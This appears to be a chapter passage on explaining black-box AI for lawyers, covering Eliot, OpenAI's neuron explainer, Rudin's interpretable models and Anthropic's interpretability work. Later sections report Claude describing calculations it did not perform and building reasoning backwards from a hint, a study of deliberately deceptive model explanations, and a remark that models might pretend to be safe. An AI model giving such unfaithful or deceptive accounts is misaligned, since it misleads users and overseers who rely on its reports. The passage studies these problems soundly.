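Eliot doesn't make clear which side he is on. In his paper on argumentation, he comes close to demanding reasons when he writes that people can't normally conduct legal argument "in a hidden or obscured manner". In his paper on prediction, he asks separately whether a method is open to inspection and whether the system can explain how it worked, but he doesn't say which the law needs. He also remarks that a predicted rationale may not be the "true basis" of a ruling, which is the main worry of those who want to see inside the system.

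Eliot is less careful when he imagines a future in which courts rely more on AI than on human judges. He supposes that such AI will be "explicative and thus presumably transparent", which would make its rulings easier to predict. But transparency doesn't follow from explanation, because a system could write fluent reasons for every ruling and still be a black box. He partly concedes this in the next sentence, where he allows that the AI might have become opaque.

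## How far AI systems can be explained

Eliot is cautious about how far black-box AI systems can be explained. In the title of his article on the mysteries of AI legal reasoning, he wrote only that a new tool "could aid" in unlocking them. In the text, he wrote that the difficulty is making sense of computations that anyone can trace.

The article's opening doesn't name the tool, but it was probably the neuron explainer that OpenAI released in May 2023, which uses one AI model to explain the inner workings of another, as the article's title describes. The timing also fits, because Eliot refers back to five sensible ways for lawyers to use generative AI, which he had listed that March in *Practical Use Of Generative AI For Legal Services And Law Practices* (2023).

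### One neuron at a time

The neurons in question are units like A and B in the loan example. OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller language model from 2019, in three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 receives passages of text, with numbers showing how strongly the neuron reacted to each word, and writes a short description such as "words about deadlines".
2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will react to each word.
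3. Compare: a program scores the description by how well the predictions correlate with the neuron's real reactions. A perfect match scores 1.

Here are some invented numbers for the "deadlines" neuron:

| Word | Predicted reaction | Real reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deadline | 8 | 8 |
| expired | 8 | 6 |
| judge | 0 | 2 |
| wall | 0 | 0 |
| violin | 0 | 8 |

The description scores 0.95 on the first four words. When the violin is included, the score drops to 0.55 because the neuron also reacts to something unrelated to deadlines. The method is attractive because it gives a numerical measure of faithfulness, which most post-hoc explanations lack.

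In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, most of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons scored low. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, which left some 306,000 to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, but human descriptions were still better. The method also worked less well on larger models, which are the ones lawyers use.

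OpenAI acknowledged the reasons. A neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, like the one above, or to a concept people have no word for, like unit B in the loan model. A description also covers only what activates the neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the network. A neuron that reacts to periods might help the network capitalize the next word or count sentences. So a lawyer couldn't tell from even a perfect description of the "deadlines" neuron whether a deadline had affected the program's advice.

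*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an outside test of OpenAI's neuron descriptions, was harsher. It checked whether a neuron reacts to all and only the texts that refer to the described concept, and whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. It found high error rates and little or no causal effect, even for the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* raises another problem, which is that a more powerful model explained a weaker one, and it isn't clear that the more powerful model is trustworthy.

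Eliot had reason to be wary of descriptions written by GPT-4, which can contain the errors, logical fallacies and made-up content he listed among the limits of generative AI in March 2023. A year later, he predicted on his podcast that the next advances in AI and law would come from neuro-symbolic hybrids. He had already warned against neglecting them in 2022, so the success of chatbots doesn't seem to have changed his mind about them.

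### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who wants interpretable models in criminal justice, thinks that explaining black boxes is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the black box and nobody would need the black box. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who puts this as a dilemma: if the explanations are always right, the system is no longer a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, people can't trust them.

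In a hypothetical example, a lender's black box decides 1,000 loan applications, and the lender explains the decisions with a simple points table. The table gives the same answer as the black box in 950 cases and a different answer in the other 50, an error rate of 5%. If the black box refused 200 people and all 50 errors are among them, a quarter of the people who most want an explanation get one that implies they should have had the loan. Some of the other 150 explanations may also be wrong, because two models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons.

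The dilemma is less convincing when an explanation is meant to describe only part of the model. In the loan example, the letter about missed payments was true even though it left out job tenure, and the lender could write it without understanding the model. Rudin's argument works against a stand-in meant to describe the whole model, but it doesn't show that every statement about a black box is unreliable.

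Her better argument is that the black box is often unnecessary. She offered a replacement for COMPAS, the secret risk score in the Wisconsin case, that fits on an index card. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. People may well object that the rule treats young men worse than young women, but they and a defendant's lawyer can raise that objection because they can see the rule.

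In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), an interview, Rudin explains why simple models do so well. Data about loans, crime and health are noisy. If 100 loan applicants have identical files and 80 of them repay, no model, however complex, can do better than approve them all and be wrong about 20. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under what she calls very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones on data with this kind of noise.

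She came to this view while working on New York's power grid, where some cable installation records dated from the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power engineers could read them and point out mistakes in both the models and the data, and accuracy ended up higher than with the black boxes. This is only one project, but it is a believable account of working with messy data. Doctors who could read the pneumonia model would have spotted the rule about asthma in the same way.

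Noisy data also tend to allow many different models that predict about equally well, which Rudin calls a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film. Some of them are usually simple. Having many good models to choose from makes explanation difficult even when the models are transparent. A lender may truthfully say that its model refused an applicant because of missed payments, even though an equally accurate model would have approved her. She could reasonably ask why the lender chose its model. Rudin suggests looking at the whole set to see which facts matter to every good model and which matter only to some.

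Kayser-Bril thinks lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads. His proposal is hard to object to, but somebody has to look for the simple model first, and a company that sells black boxes has little reason to do so.

None of this helps much with images or language. Unlike a fact in a loan file, a single pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody has written a points table that can recognize a cyclist. Still, Rudin's group has built image classifiers that base each label on visible similarities between parts of the picture and parts of known examples, and CW-Net passes a car's planning through named concepts with little loss of performance. For language, no interpretable model comes anywhere near a modern chatbot at drafting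 a brief, so anyone who wants to explain a chatbot has to look inside it.

### Finding concepts inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the concepts and computations inside a trained neural network. OpenAI's neuron explainer was an early attempt to automate this work, and it struggled partly because single neurons are the wrong thing to describe. Suppose the neuron in the table reacts with 8 to both deadlines and violins, while a second neuron reacts with 6 to deadlines and −6 to violins. The first neuron alone can't distinguish the two concepts, but the pair can, because (8, 6) means a deadline and (8, −6) means a violin.

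The AI company Anthropic uses a method called dictionary learning to find such patterns across thousands of numbers at once. A training program looks for a "dictionary" of patterns that can rebuild the network's internal numbers while using only a few patterns at a time. Roughly, it minimizes

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x is the list of internal numbers, dᵢ is a pattern, fᵢ is how active that pattern is, and λ sets the penalty for using many patterns. Nobody tells the program which concepts to look for. Researchers name the patterns afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

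In May 2024 Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted millions of patterns, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that pattern far beyond its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. The pattern thus passed the kind of causal test that OpenAI's neuron descriptions failed. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives friendship, screwdrivers and Paris as examples of concepts the method can locate, and says that researchers can work out what a model is "thinking" only "to some limited degree".

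The patterns accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the internal numbers Anthropic studied, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran a more telling check in 2024. They replaced some of GPT-4's internal numbers with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million patterns. The model's performance fell to what they would expect if OpenAI had trained it with about a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary evidently left out information that matters a lot to performance.

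In March 2025 Anthropic moved from finding concepts in a model to tracing how they influence one another as it produces an answer. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a test in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found the concept "rabbit" active before the second line had begun, though they had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

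### Asking the chatbot

Lawyers can get an explanation from a chatbot much more easily by asking it, but the same research from March 2025 shows that this explanation can be inaccurate. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two routes at once, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from.

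The researchers also gave Claude a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute. Claude described a calculation in its answer, but they found no trace of one inside the network. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hint. Similarly, a lawyer who mentions that she thinks a claim is out of time may get reasoning constructed to reach that conclusion.

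The method captures only part of what a network computes, so failing to find the calculation does not quite prove that none took place. Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyze. The addition example is firmer evidence, because there they found a different computation from the one Claude described.

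Unfaithful explanations can also do harm. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarizes a randomized trial in which deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The researchers made that model deceptive deliberately, which isn't the case for a chatbot that misdescribes its arithmetic. But in both cases, readers can't tell whether an explanation is true from how persuasive it is.

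Models sometimes report correctly on their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, notes that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from a made-up story. Lindsey therefore inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's internal numbers, asked whether the model noticed anything, and checked the answer against what he had inserted. The paper reports that models can in some scenarios detect the insertion and name the concept. The best ones, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did so only about 20% of the time, a figure that MediaPost's *AI Consciousness And Introspection, If Real, Destroys Trust* repeats.

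That is more than most people would have guessed, but far too little for a court to rely on. Naming a concept somebody has just inserted is also much easier than explaining why a program advised a client to drop her case. Improvement would have a drawback too. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) mentions that introspection could make models safer, or just better at pretending to be safe.

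Anthropic's 2026 research may help explain the mixed results. In *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, Forrest and Caravello discuss a tool the company built to observe what it calls a "global workspace" inside its models, made up of representations that a model can put into words. If much of the computation happens outside that workspace, as with the two routes to 95, a chatbot could accurately report some of the workspace's contents but have no access to the computation outside it.

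### Mechanistic interpretability in late 2026

Joshua Batson of Anthropic told Fortune in March 2025 that within a year or two "we're going to know more about how these models think" than about how people do, because researchers can run any experiment they like on a model. He may be right, but human thinking is poorly understood, and a lender or a court needs to understand a model much better than that.

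Experiments on models can also mislead. Researchers can copy a network's internal activity from one prompt and paste it into the response to another, and they have used this to find where a model stores a fact. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), they can sometimes change the same fact by altering a different part of the network. An explanation that locates the six-year limit in one place may therefore be true and still miss another place that matters just as much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews at length what the field still couldn't do, and its contributors included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who aren't hostile to the field.

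Dictionary learning has had setbacks too. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that the patterns it finds were worse than a probe at detecting harmful requests. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to answer one question. The team then put less effort into dictionary learning. A probe doesn't explain how a model works, but that doesn't matter much when the goal is only to flag harmful requests.

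The practical gains seem to be in monitoring models for warning signs. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to monitor character traits such as a tendency to flatter users. Researchers compare a model's average internal numbers when it shows the trait with those when it doesn't, then use the difference as a direction to monitor. In October 2026, two quantitative analysts at the bank Barclays presented their own method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability in a podcast by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*.

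Such a monitor could help the homeowner's lawyer find out whether a chatbot is praising her case because she seems to want praise, though it wouldn't show whether the case is good.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that researchers had a real chance of fully revealing a model's inner workings, but that AI was further ahead and advancing very quickly. That pace is a problem for any explanation of a particular model. The 2024 dictionary was made for Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers have to train and check a new one for each model that replaces it.
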